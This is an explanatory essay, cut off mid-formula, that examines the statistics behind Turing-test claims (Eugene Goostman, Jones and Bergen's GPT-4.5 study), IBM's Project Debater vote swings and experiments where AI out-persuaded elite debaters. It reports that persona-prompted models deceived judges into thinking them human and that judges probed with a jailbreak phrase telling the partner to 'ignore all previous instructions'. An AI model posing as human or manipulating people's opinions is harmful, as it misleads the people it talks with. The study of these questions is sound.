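Eugene's score of 10 out of 30 would probably have varied if the organisers had repeated the event with different judges. The usual 95 per cent interval for its true rate is about 17 to 53 per cent. If the true rate were 17.3 per cent, Eugene would convince ten or more of 30 judges only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 52.8 per cent, Eugene would convince ten or fewer equally rarely. The score therefore doesn't establish that Eugene's true rate was above 30 per cent. For an observed score of one third to do that, the organisers would have needed about 770 judges.

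Five programs took part, and together they fooled the judges in 30 of 150 rounds, or 20 per cent. If each program had a true success rate of 20 per cent, how likely is it that at least one would have passed?

- The probability that a program gets past exactly k judges is C(30, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(30−k), where C(30, k) is the number of ways of choosing k judges from 30.
- Adding this up for k = 0 to 9 gives 0.939, the probability that a program falls short of ten. The probability that it reaches ten is 0.061.
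- The probability that all five fall short is 0.939^5, or about 0.73.
- The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.73, or about 27 per cent.

This estimate is approximate because the same judges assessed all five programs, so their verdicts may not have been independent. The programs may also have differed in quality. Equally good programs would produce scores as spread out as 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 only about 8 per cent of the time, so Eugene may well have been better than some of its rivals. Even so, an event with five mediocre entrants would have had roughly a one in four chance of producing a claimed pass. Warwick and Shah had also run similar tests in 2008 and 2012, which gave programs further chances to pass.

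### Language models in two-party and three-party tests

Large language models changed the results, at first in two-party tests. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. When the partner was a model, players mistook it for a person 40 per cent of the time, which the organisers of the 2014 test would have counted as a pass.

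A judge in a two-party test can compare the partner only with an idea of how people talk, and may be inclined to call everyone human. A three-party test removes both problems. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) notes that judges had called GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of two-party conversations. In other researchers' three-party tests of older language models, judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

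Jones and Bergen released their own three-party results in 2025 and published the final version in May 2026. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight five-minute rounds, four as judge and four as hidden human. Judges had to choose one partner as the human and could not answer "unsure". After exclusions, 1,023 rounds remained.

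They tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with and without a persona prompt, an instruction telling the model what kind of person to pretend to be. The prompt described an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, the models were still told that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. For comparison, they also tested the older model GPT-4o, without a persona, and a version of ELIZA. A machine's win rate is the share of rounds in which the judge picked it as the human.

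| Program | Students | Prolific | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 72.8% |
| LLaMa with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 56.3% |
| LLaMa without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 21.6% |

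This design avoids most of the statistical problems of 2014. Each judge met GPT-4.5 with the persona only once, so its 254 rounds come from 254 judges, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 67 to 78 per cent. In 2014 the organisers picked the best of five programs and announced its score from the same rounds. Jones and Bergen picked the best performers from seven models and five prompts in an earlier study, then tested them on new judges. They also registered their hypotheses in advance.

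ELIZA served as a check that the judges were trying. A win rate of 50 per cent could mean that a machine imitates a person perfectly, or that bored judges are clicking at random. If the judges had been clicking at random, ELIZA would also have scored 50 per cent.

Eugene's 2014 score is statistically compatible with its being no more convincing than ELIZA. If Eugene's true rate had been 23.3 per cent, the same as ELIZA's, it would still have convinced ten or more of the 30 judges about 14 per cent of the time. ELIZA's rate is itself uncertain, since it comes from 133 rounds. Allowing for that, two equally convincing programs would show a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in four. The forced-choice estimate of 22 per cent is even closer to ELIZA's rate. This doesn't show that the two programs were equally good. Thirty judges are too few to tell, Eugene's interval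 also reaches above 50 per cent, and the judges of 2014 had met fewer chatbots and used a different score sheet.

### Which questions exposed the machine

Judges mostly made small talk or asked about feelings, opinions and experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of rounds. Jones and Bergen found that judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. Weintraub had suggested typing gibberish in 1991, when the rules forbade it. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful; the models had learned from a great deal of writing about such things.

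Judges chose their own questions, so it is hard to know whether the strange questions worked or whether better judges happened to ask them. Jones and Bergen could have settled this by assigning questions at random. They recorded the judges' reasons, the most common of which concerned style, such as a typo or a casual phrase. A more reliable sign was that a partner didn't know something, because a modern language model has to give less knowledgeable answers than it could to pass for a person. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

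The students were better judges than the Prolific participants against every program. They asked more logic and mathematics questions, and they could ask about lunch spots on campus. But they were about 18 years younger on average, and the models received slightly different background information in the two samples, so the cause is unclear. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made people better judges.

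### Fifteen minutes instead of five

After Shanahan complained that five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and 15-minute rounds. Nobody could finish early, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 rounds (59.3 per cent), LLaMa in 84 of 151 (55.6 per cent) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (16.8 per cent).

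GPT-5's lower figure doesn't isolate the effect of the extra ten minutes, because the model changed as well. LLaMa gives a fairer comparison, with a win rate among Prolific participants of 65 per cent in the five-minute rounds and 56 per cent in the longer ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine, so longer conversations may help judges a little, or not at all. Even in the longer rounds, judges did not reliably recognise either model. No test of this design has yet used conversations lasting several hours, expert judges or prizes for correct answers.

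### Who deserves credit for the persona

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its rounds and did not do significantly better than ELIZA. People worked out what kind of character would fool the judges, so the model may not deserve all the credit for doing so. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able to figure out how.

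Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. The reply seems good enough for the conversation itself, because the prompt named a type of person and the model had to produce every answer to questions nobody had seen beforehand. It is less convincing for the choice of character, which mattered a great deal.

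In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Segersven and Henttonen tried to remove the human author of the role prompt by asking ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own. They gave it the same description of the experiment that the human participants received, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They ran the test in Finnish in May 2026 and expected the model to fail, because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language.

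The 36 judges made 17 correct and 16 incorrect final choices, and three were undecided. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, although the typical judge asked only about five questions. Half the judges began by looking at the language, which was the least reliable method. They often took colloquial Finnish as proof of a person, but the model could also write it well. Questions that probed the known limits of language models worked better.

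Segersven and Henttonen decided beforehand that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. A small sample makes such a test easier to pass. Excluding undecided judges, 17 out of 33 were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 34 to 69 per cent. The study also had no weak program such as ELIZA to show what these judges could detect. The result is good evidence that a model can write a usable role for itself, but weaker evidence that Finns can't recognise the model when it plays that role.

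### Clues that the judges miss

Judges may fail to identify a machine because its text really is the same as a person's, or because they overlook clues in it. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), published in October, separates these two explanations. Its 3,824 human judges read written answers instead of holding conversations. Each judge saw a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, a question about it, and two answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Half the judges had to find the human's answer and half the machine's. Zhao and colleagues used only correct answers, so nobody could spot the machine by its mistakes.

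Judges were scored on how well they told the answers apart, with zero meaning chance. When GPT-4 had written the machine's answers, people scored 1.10 at finding the human and 1.36 at finding the machine. With GPT-5, these scores fell to 0.27 and 0.77. But a simple statistical model using twelve features of the text, including length, punctuation and typing errors, still identified the source of the GPT-5 answers about 92 per cent of the time. GPT-5 scored above 2.0 on both tasks as the judge.

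People therefore made poor use of the clues available. Many still relied on length, which had given GPT-4 away but no longer distinguished GPT-5 from a person. However, nobody had asked the models to imitate people, so a model with a persona prompt might leave fewer clues. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) addresses that question more directly by having language models judge 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's study.

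### Imitation, deception and intelligence

Jones and Bergen's results leave little doubt that a language model can stand in for a stranger in a short typed conversation. It is less clear whether GPT-4.5 is indistinguishable from a person, because judges chose it over the real person in 73 per cent of rounds, and someone who reversed every verdict would have been right that often. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of a human, and that GPT-4.5 matched that idea better than most real people did. They add that the people might have done as well if they, like GPT-4.5, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

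Imitating a particular person for an audience of friends is harder. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one author's private messages. When friends and colleagues chatted with both the author and the system, they picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system took the author's place against a friend who was also imitating the author, judges picked the system in 7 of 10. The researchers point out that with so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from chance. The rules also banned personal questions unrelated to the set topic, the kind a suspicious friend would surely ask, such as what the judge had given the author for a birthday.

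Jones told UC San Diego that the Turing test "is a game about lying for the models". The judges in his study knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and most still took the machine for the human. Someone who meets a stranger online has no such warning and no real person to compare the stranger with. But the researchers had told the models to pose as human, so the study shows that models can deceive people in this way when told to, but not that they would do it without being asked.

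It is harder to argue that passing the test shows intelligence. Warwick and Shah themselves denied that it shows human-like intelligence. Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can't win with simple tricks alone, because in each round it has to seem more human than an actual person. ELIZA, which relies on such tricks, won fewer than a quarter of its rounds, which gives their argument some support. But GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36 to 73 per cent when it was told to adopt a persona and use slang. The model was the same, so the increase doesn't reflect greater intelligence.

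The judges partly determine what a Turing test measures. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), language models were both judges and contestants. One model imitated another, and the imitated model had to tell the imitator from a real copy of itself. The resulting ranking of nine models was consistent with standard benchmarks. The judging models considered style but also asked science and logic questions, which most of Jones and Bergen's human judges never did.

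## Winning an audience's vote: IBM's Project Debater

The people who watched IBM's Project Debater argue in public knew which speaker was the machine, unlike the judges in a Turing test. They voted on the motion before and after the debate, and the score was the vote swing, the change in their support for the motion.

Intelligence Squared US is a public debate series that began in 2006. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) explains that the winner is the side with the larger gain in its share of the audience vote from before the debate to after it. Both sides can gain because undecided people make up their minds. On the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favour won by gaining 20 percentage points, while the side against gained 5.

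A swing in the vote measures how one audience's declared opinions changed during one debate. It doesn't directly measure how good the arguments were or how much the audience learned, and it can't show whether the change lasted.

### The first debates, June 2018

IBM researchers started work on Project Debater in 2012, the year after the company's Watson won *Jeopardy!*. IBM first showed the system to the press in June 2018 at its San Francisco offices. Noa Ovadia, the 2016 Israeli national debating champion, argued against subsidies for space exploration, and Dan Zafrir, another Israeli debater, argued against wider use of telemedicine. According to IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*, the company chose the motions from a curated list but had never trained the system on them.

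About 40 people watched, including "a fair few IBM employees", according to IFLScience's *First-ever public debate between robot and human ends in a draw*. VentureBeat's *IBM debuts Project Debater, experimental AI that argues with humans* reports that the machine won over nine of them on telemedicine. On space exploration, Ovadia moved two people to her side overall, according to Open to Debate's *An IBM computer debates humans, and wins, in a new, nuanced competition*. A couple of people voting differently would have erased her lead. Headlines called the event a win for the computer or a draw, although KQED's *IBM computer proves formidable against 2 human debaters* notes that IBM did not try to declare a winner.

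In both debates the audience rated the machine worse than the human at delivery but better for the amount of information it conveyed, according to The Irish Times' *Man 1, machine 1*. Some of its statements were odd. It said space exploration was more important than good roads, better schools or better health care, and in the middle of one argument it said "Scott Pelley voiceover", apparently a scrap of text about the American television journalist.

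### The debate with Harish Natarajan

The larger event took place on 11 February 2019, on the eve of IBM's Think conference in San Francisco. *An IBM AI Debates Humans*, in Scientific American, puts the audience at about 800. *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* (Carville and Kahn, 2019) describes them as mostly journalists, technology industry workers and software engineers. John Donvan, host of Intelligence Squared US, moderated. Project Debater's opponent was Harish Natarajan, the 2012 European champion and a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championship.

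The motion was that governments should subsidise preschool. Government Technology's *Human bests IBM's Project Debater AI in public showdown* reports that IBM chose it. Both contestants learned the motion only 15 minutes before they began. Slonim and colleagues, who built the system, state that they never used this motion in its training data. Each side gave two four-minute speeches and a two-minute closing statement. The machine argued for the motion and spoke first in each round, which gave Natarajan the last word.

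Project Debater cited studies to argue that preschool helps poor children, improves their later results and reduces crime, and it called helping the less fortunate a moral duty. Natarajan answered that such subsidies are often a giveaway to middle-class families whose children would attend anyway, and that the money could do more for the poor elsewhere. The machine replied to some of his points, but TechTarget (2019) observed that it largely failed to address the limits on government budgets, which Natarajan raised several times.

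Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019) gives the votes below, except the final undecided share, which follows by subtraction.

| Position | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% | −17 points |
| Against (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% | +17 points |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Synced (2019) also reports Natarajan's rise from 13 to 30 per cent, and iTnews' *IBM's Project Debater loses live debate to human champion* (2019) confirms the gain of 17 points. The machine lost those same 17 points. VentureBeat wrote on the day that the two had "appeared to fight to a draw" because 17 per cent had changed their minds on each side, but this counts the same swing twice.

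IBM conceded defeat the next day and called the debate a milestone, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019). Ranit Aharonov, who managed the project, told reporters that beating people at debate was "not really an interesting goal". She would count the debate as a win if the audience left thinking that such exchanges could improve the way people make decisions. That is a reasonable goal, but a vote on preschool could not measure whether IBM had achieved it.

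### Room to gain

Slonim and colleagues point out that the first vote left the two sides with very different amounts to gain. A side could gain only from the people who did not already support it before the debate. The machine could gain at most 21 percentage points, from the 13 per cent of the audience against the motion and the 8 per cent undecided, while Natarajan could gain up to 87. One way to correct for this is to divide each side's gain by the most it could have gained.

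- Natarajan gained 17 of a possible 87 points, or 19.5 per cent of his room.
- The same fraction of the machine's room is 0.195 × 21, or about 4 points.
- To match his 17 points outright, the machine would have had to win over 17 of 21, or 81 per cent of everyone not already on its side.

The correction lowers the machine's target from 17 points to 4, which the machine still missed because its side lost support. However, the totals combine people who moved in opposite directions. Suppose the undecided people stayed undecided and each speaker converted the same fraction, *p*, of the other's supporters. Natarajan would gain 79*p* points and lose 13*p*, a net gain of 66*p*. Setting 66*p* equal to 17 gives a *p* of about 26 per cent. Roughly 20 points would have moved to Natarajan and 3 to the machine, leaving the 62 and 30 per cent that the audience recorded.

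Two equally persuasive speakers, in the sense that each converted the same share of the other side, could therefore have produced this result. It would also have occurred if Natarajan had converted 22 per cent of the machine's supporters and the machine had converted nobody. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how each person voted both times.

Intelligence Squared US has recorded such individual changes at its own debates since 2012. *Winning a Debate* analysed 88 of these debates and found six in which the official winner had persuaded a smaller share of both the undecided and the opposing side than the loser had. One was a June 2018 debate on whether "safe spaces" are dangerous. The side arguing that they are began with 57 per cent of the vote. It won over 39 per cent of the undecided, compared with 33 per cent for the other side. It also converted 44 per cent of the audience members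 who had opposed it, while losing 26 per cent of its own supporters. It still finished one point down, and the other side gained ten points and won.

The correction for room to gain rests on the doubtful assumption that everyone who did not already support a side was equally easy to persuade. If many of the 79 per cent had never thought much about preschool funding, they may have been easier to move than the 13 per cent who opposed a popular policy, which would make the correction too small. It would be too large if most of the 79 per cent had firm views.

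It also implies that evenly matched speakers should push any audience towards an even split. In Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues instead that if the teams are equally good on average, an audience that starts at 30 to 70 should on average finish there, because new information shouldn't move people in a predictable direction. By that standard, the machine should get no allowance for arguing the popular side. A third rule, counting only the final vote, would have given the machine a 62 to 30 win, but mostly because people already held the view it was defending.

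### How often the popular side loses

Tabarrok's assumption did not match the data. Robin Hanson, another economist, had compiled the results of the first 27 Intelligence Squared US debates after an audience moved away from his opponent's popular position. In *Why Refuse To Debate*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he reports that the side with less support at the start "almost always gains a lot". Hanson guessed that a view seems more plausible when it gets half the time in a serious debate.

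Tabarrok suspected that many people who called themselves undecided were lying. In one debate, 30 per cent of the audience claimed to have no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex, which he found hard to believe. A person who hides an opinion in the first vote and reveals it in the second looks like a convert. Gene Epstein, who runs the Soho Forum debates in New York, also warns in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that people can game a before-and-after vote, though he believes most are sincere. Hidden opinions among the undecided can't explain much of Natarajan's gain, since only 8 per cent of the audience called themselves undecided both before and after the debate.

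Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, looked at a larger set of 119 debates and again found that popular positions tended to lose support, though the effect varied by topic. It was strongest on science and technology. On economic and political motions, which surely include preschool subsidies, a popular position was about as likely to gain support as an unpopular one.

But few debates start as lopsided as IBM's did. *Winning a Debate* found only seven in which the side in favour began with 60 per cent or more, and that side lost six of them. If each debate were a coin toss, six or more losses in seven would happen about 6 per cent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but weak. The pattern did not clearly appear when the popular side was against the motion. These analyses also use the same series of debates, so they don't independently confirm one another.

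The starting vote probably helped Natarajan, but it is hard to say by how much. His gain was large even for this kind of contest. In Drutman's figures, which exclude undecided voters, the average winner gained 10.3 points and the median winner on political motions gained 7.6. By the same measure, support for preschool subsidies fell from 86 to 67 per cent, a shift of more than 18 points. A Fortune report later that year said that Natarajan had "narrowly defeated" the machine, but these figures suggest that his win was not narrow.

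### Persuasion, argument and information

Vote swings seem to have some connection with argument quality, so Natarajan may have gained votes because he had the better arguments. Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, built a statistical model of 118 Intelligence Squared US debates. The model picked the winner 66 per cent of the time using only features of the speakers' language, and 74 per cent of the time when it also estimated which lines of argument were strong for each side.

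The model had learned partly from who won, so it could have rated an argument as strong merely because winners used it. Wang and colleagues therefore asked people to rate the arguments without knowing the results. They judged 44 per cent of the winners' topics to be strong, against 30 per cent of the losers'. These ratings are better evidence than the model's that strong arguments help a side win, but other factors could still have a large influence.

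One factor in winning a debate is how speakers respond to each other. Zhang and colleagues found that, during open discussion, winning teams took up more of their opponents' points, usually to challenge them. IBM's format had no open discussion, but Project Debater's failure to answer the budget argument looks like the same weakness. The economist Bryan Caplan suspects, in Bet On It's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, that success also depends on appealing to what people like to be seen to believe. The first vote already reflects the obvious appeals, so a slightly less obvious one has more effect. Natarajan's claim that the money could help poor people more if governments spent it elsewhere would fit.

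Delivery was another difference. Carville and Kahn thought a person's biggest advantage over the machine, which spoke in a synthetic female voice, was the ability to use tone and pauses. Noam Slonim, who led the project, told Scientific American's podcast that the system concentrated on logos, Aristotle's term for persuasion by argument, and that people were much better at appealing to emotion (Amer, *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*). He thought this might explain some of the results. That is plausible, but nobody could separate the effects of voice and content in a single debate. Having an actor read the machine's speeches to half the audience would have helped to separate them.

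After the debate, 58 per cent of the audience said Project Debater had better enriched their knowledge, and 20 per cent said Natarajan had. This question measured the audience's impressions, and a quiz on preschool before and after the debate would have been a better test of learning. Slonim reports that the machine scored higher on this question in almost all its debates with people. He also believes audiences trust the data a machine presents. If so, some of Project Debater's lead may have come from the audience knowing which speaker was the machine.

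Some of the machine's information was a little unreliable. iTnews noticed that it dated a quotation about preschool by the Australian politician Gough Whitlam to 1973, when it came from a 1972 speech, and that the quotation lacked some context. The machine could search and produce more in the time than Natarajan could. It searched about 10 billion sentences while he made notes on scrap paper. Reciting more facts could easily make a speaker seem more informative without winning any votes, particularly from people who already agreed.

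The audience voted again straight after the debate, so the swing doesn't measure how long the change lasted. There is some reason to doubt that it lasted. Le Pennec and Pons (2019) studied surveys from 62 elections and found that televised debates did not affect how people decided to vote. But opinions on preschool funding may be less settled than opinions about candidates, so the finding isn't proof that the people Natarajan won over changed back.

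### How the system made a speech

Project Debater predates the large language models that passed Turing tests, and it worked quite differently. Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that a single model could handle a whole debate, so they divided the task among four modules.

1. *Argument mining* found material in about 400 million newspaper articles. The team had already split these into sentences and indexed them by their words and subjects. Given a motion, the module retrieved sentences likely to contain a claim or evidence, ranked them with neural networks, and classified each as for or against. It also looked for arguments that the opponent might use.
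2. *The argument knowledge base* held general arguments, counter-arguments, quotations and analogies that could serve in many debates. People had written these or edited them by hand. The argument that a ban creates a black market, for example, can be used about alcohol or the organ trade. The module had to decide where such an argument applied, since, as Slonim pointed out, a ban on internet cookies would hardly have people selling them on street corners.
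3. *Argument rebuttal* began with a list of claims the opponent might make. IBM's Watson software turned the opponent's speech into text, and the module checked which of the listed claims had come up, then picked a reply to each.
4. *Debate construction* removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and arranged them in paragraphs according to a template. It followed rules that the team had written.

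Project Debater could appear to follow an opponent and still miss the main point because of how its rebuttal module worked. The module mainly recognised claims on its list, together with a few emotive words such as "harmful" that triggered prepared replies. If an opponent made an important argument in a form the system hadn't anticipated, it might have no reply.

Slonim and colleagues counted where the words came from in the speeches that the system produced on 78 motions.

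| Type of content | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Arguments mined from newspapers | 41.8% |
| Argument knowledge base | 27.0% |
| Stock text | 17.6% |
| Rebuttal | 11.3% |
| Introducing the opponent's claims before rebutting them | 2.4% |

Less than 18 per cent of Project Debater's words were stock text, and the rest came from more advanced components. But people had also written or edited the text in the knowledge base, which together with the stock text supplied about 45 per cent of the words. The mined arguments came from journalists, and Aharonov told VentureBeat that the system took many of its phrases from the sources as they were, with some rephrasing.

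This counts only partly against the authorship premise, that the machine produced the performance unaided. Human debaters also quote studies and reuse old arguments, and no person chose the machine's arguments during the 15 minutes of preparation. The machine itself found relevant material on a motion it had not met in training, sorted it by side and arranged it. It contributed less to the wording and the general arguments, so its best lines are poor evidence of its skill with language. The joke that opened the 2019 debate, that Natarajan had probably never debated a machine, was part of a scripted greeting, as the organisers told the audience.

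### Ratings on 78 motions

A single debate can't show how much of the result is due to the speaker rather than the motion, the side or the order of speeches. Slonim and colleagues addressed part of this problem by collecting blind ratings of opening speeches on 78 motions. Fifteen raters read each speech and scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for the motion. Project Debater scored higher than the other automatic systems and lower than human experts.

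The automatic systems included a summariser and GPT-2, an early language model that the team had trained further for the task. Project Debater also beat speeches made by stringing together arguments that people had written or checked. Those speeches had no narrative connecting the arguments, so Project Debater may have won more because of how it arranged its arguments than because of the arguments themselves. The human experts' lead over the machine was modest but statistically significant. The raters only read the speeches, which removed the machine's disadvantage in delivery.

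To assess more of a debate, the team then had 20 raters per motion read an opening speech by Project Debater, an opposing speech by a human expert and a second speech by Project Debater. The raters scored how far they agreed that the first speaker was giving "a decent performance". The average score was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions (64 per cent), and at or below the neutral score of 3 on only three motions.

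To check the raters, the team replaced the second speech with one Project Debater had written for a different motion. Scores fell, so the raters were paying some attention to whether the reply made sense. But "decent" is a low standard, and Slonim and colleagues admit several limits. The raters judged only one side, they read the speeches instead of hearing a live debate, and no experienced human debater took the same test for comparison. The human opponent had also recorded the opposing speech in reply to another person, so nobody in this test attacked Project Debater's actual arguments.

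The team had used the same 78 motions for years and might have tuned the system to them, so they tested it on 36 new ones and found little sign of this. Its performance on the new motions was uneven: IBM's own raters scored it above 3.5 on 12 of them and below 3 on 11. Its three speeches averaged 1,496 words on the best group, about ten minutes at an ordinary speaking pace, and 793 words on the worst, a little over five minutes.

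The system ran short of material when newspapers had published little on the subject, or when its strict checks rejected most of what it found. It could also misinterpret the motion. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, it offered arguments about livestock. On a motion against subsidising athletes, it talked at length about the harm sport does to athletes' health and only partly addressed the subsidies.

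This makes IBM's choice of motion in 2019 important. Journalists and researchers have written a great deal about preschool, and IBM knew which kinds of subject suited the system. A respectable performance on that motion is poor evidence of how the machine would have done on one chosen by Natarajan or at random.

### The Cambridge Union, November 2019

In IBM's next public debate, the system argued both sides. On 21 November 2019, the Cambridge Union, a student debating society in England, debated whether AI would do more harm than good. In the week before, people had sent IBM more than 1,100 arguments through a website. *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate* (Kahn, 2019) reports that the system classed 570 as supporting the motion and 511 as opposing it, and discarded some as irrelevant. It reduced each set to five themes and presented the opening case for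 each side. Two human teams then continued the debate, with Natarajan opposing the motion.

The system made some of the same errors as in the tests. It used an argument about bias in AI as a point in AI's favour, and repeated itself once or twice. Natarajan's team won, with 52.1 per cent of the audience of 300 voting against the motion. The result doesn't count for or against the machine, which had opened for both teams. The event demonstrated opinion-summarising software that IBM was about to offer to customers.

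### Outside the "comfort zone"

When Slonim and colleagues published their full account in March 2021, they argued that debate was harder for AI than the games in which machines had beaten champions. Chess, Go and *Jeopardy!* lay within what they called AI's "comfort zone", and debate lay outside it, "in a territory where humans still prevail". They gave four reasons:

- A game has a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing and being rewarded for wins. A debate often has none.
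- The moves in a game are well defined, and a program can often calculate how good each one is. Nobody can list the possible moves in a debate or give each an objective value.
- A program can win a game with tactics that no person understands, but a debater has to persuade people who must be able to follow the argument.
- Developers had large collections of structured data for many of the earlier challenges, such as records of complete games. No comparable collection of debates existed.

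This was a fair description of the evidence in 2021. Project Debater had lost its best-known debate and scored below human experts in the blind ratings, and the language model in the same comparison did worse. But the description was too pessimistic about what would follow, because AI systems have since beaten elite debaters at persuasion in controlled experiments. Slonim and colleagues had presumed that debate was "not readily amenable to a single end-to-end solution". Large language models came much closer to such a solution than the researchers expected, by learning from enormous amounts of ordinary text instead of structured records of debates.

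## Persuasion measured in controlled experiments

Researchers compare human and machine persuaders by paying large numbers of people to discuss political issues by text. They randomly assign each person to a human or a machine, then measure how much the person's opinions change.

Random assignment gives each kind of persuader a similar mix of stubborn and undecided people, so neither side starts with more room to gain. Natarajan had that advantage against Project Debater. Some participants have a control conversation about something unrelated to politics, which shows how much people's answers shift when nobody is trying to persuade them. The experiments use many persuaders and issues, so the result doesn't depend on one debater or one motion. The researchers also register their plan in advance, so they can't choose a scoring rule after seeing the results.

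*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June and revised in November, is the largest comparison of this kind. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the three experiments that measured attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with their partner for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was a person or a machine.

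The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told the models to rely on information, which earlier work had found to be the most effective strategy. People therefore deserve some of the credit for the models' approach, as they do in the Turing tests that used persona prompts.

### The human persuaders

Much of the earlier research compared AI with ordinary people recruited online, who may not be especially persuasive or try very hard. Hackenburg and colleagues began with such a group and then looked for stronger opponents.

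To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 people over three weeks and invited roughly the best tenth to the main experiment. They also recruited 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to use, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

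Selected amateurs and debaters competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, which would be £15 if they matched the AI's persuasiveness. The debaters averaged about £8.50. A later experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Shift in attitude, compared with control | AI's lead |
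|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as random laypeople, so the choice of human baseline made a large difference. The AI still beat the debaters, and the 95 per cent interval for its lead runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It also led on each of the ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of agreement) than among those who were already sympathetic (3.7 points at the 75th). Sympathetic people had less room to increase their agreement, which may explain some of the difference.

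Averages could hide a few people who were more persuasive than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates for individual persuaders, counting debaters twice if they returned for a second experiment, and none exceeded the AI's average. This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds because the debaters had only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment, and the statistical method pulls uncertain individual scores towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 scores were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI. These data show no sign of an individual who was more persuasive than the AI, but they don't rule out that one exists.

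### What coaching changed

In games such as Go, people have improved by studying the machines that beat them. To see whether debaters could do the same, Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their old conversations, see how far each one had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

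After the training, the human persuaders wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI had led them by 6.0 points, counting only the AI conversations in the same experiment, and now led by 4.1. The training lasted only eight hours, so this doesn't rule out larger gains from a longer programme.

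### The throughput test

The debaters had copied some of the AI's methods but could not write as much or as quickly as it did. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much this mattered by slowing the AI down.

1. They measured the difference. In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words and began replying in less than a second.
2. They made some of the AI systems wait before replying, for a time that varied randomly around 92 seconds.
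3. They told these systems to write messages of about the same length as the debaters'. The models followed this instruction only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day.
4. They randomly assigned participants to the slowed AI, the ordinary AI or a coached debater, and compared the changes in attitude.

The daily target for message length was

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p),

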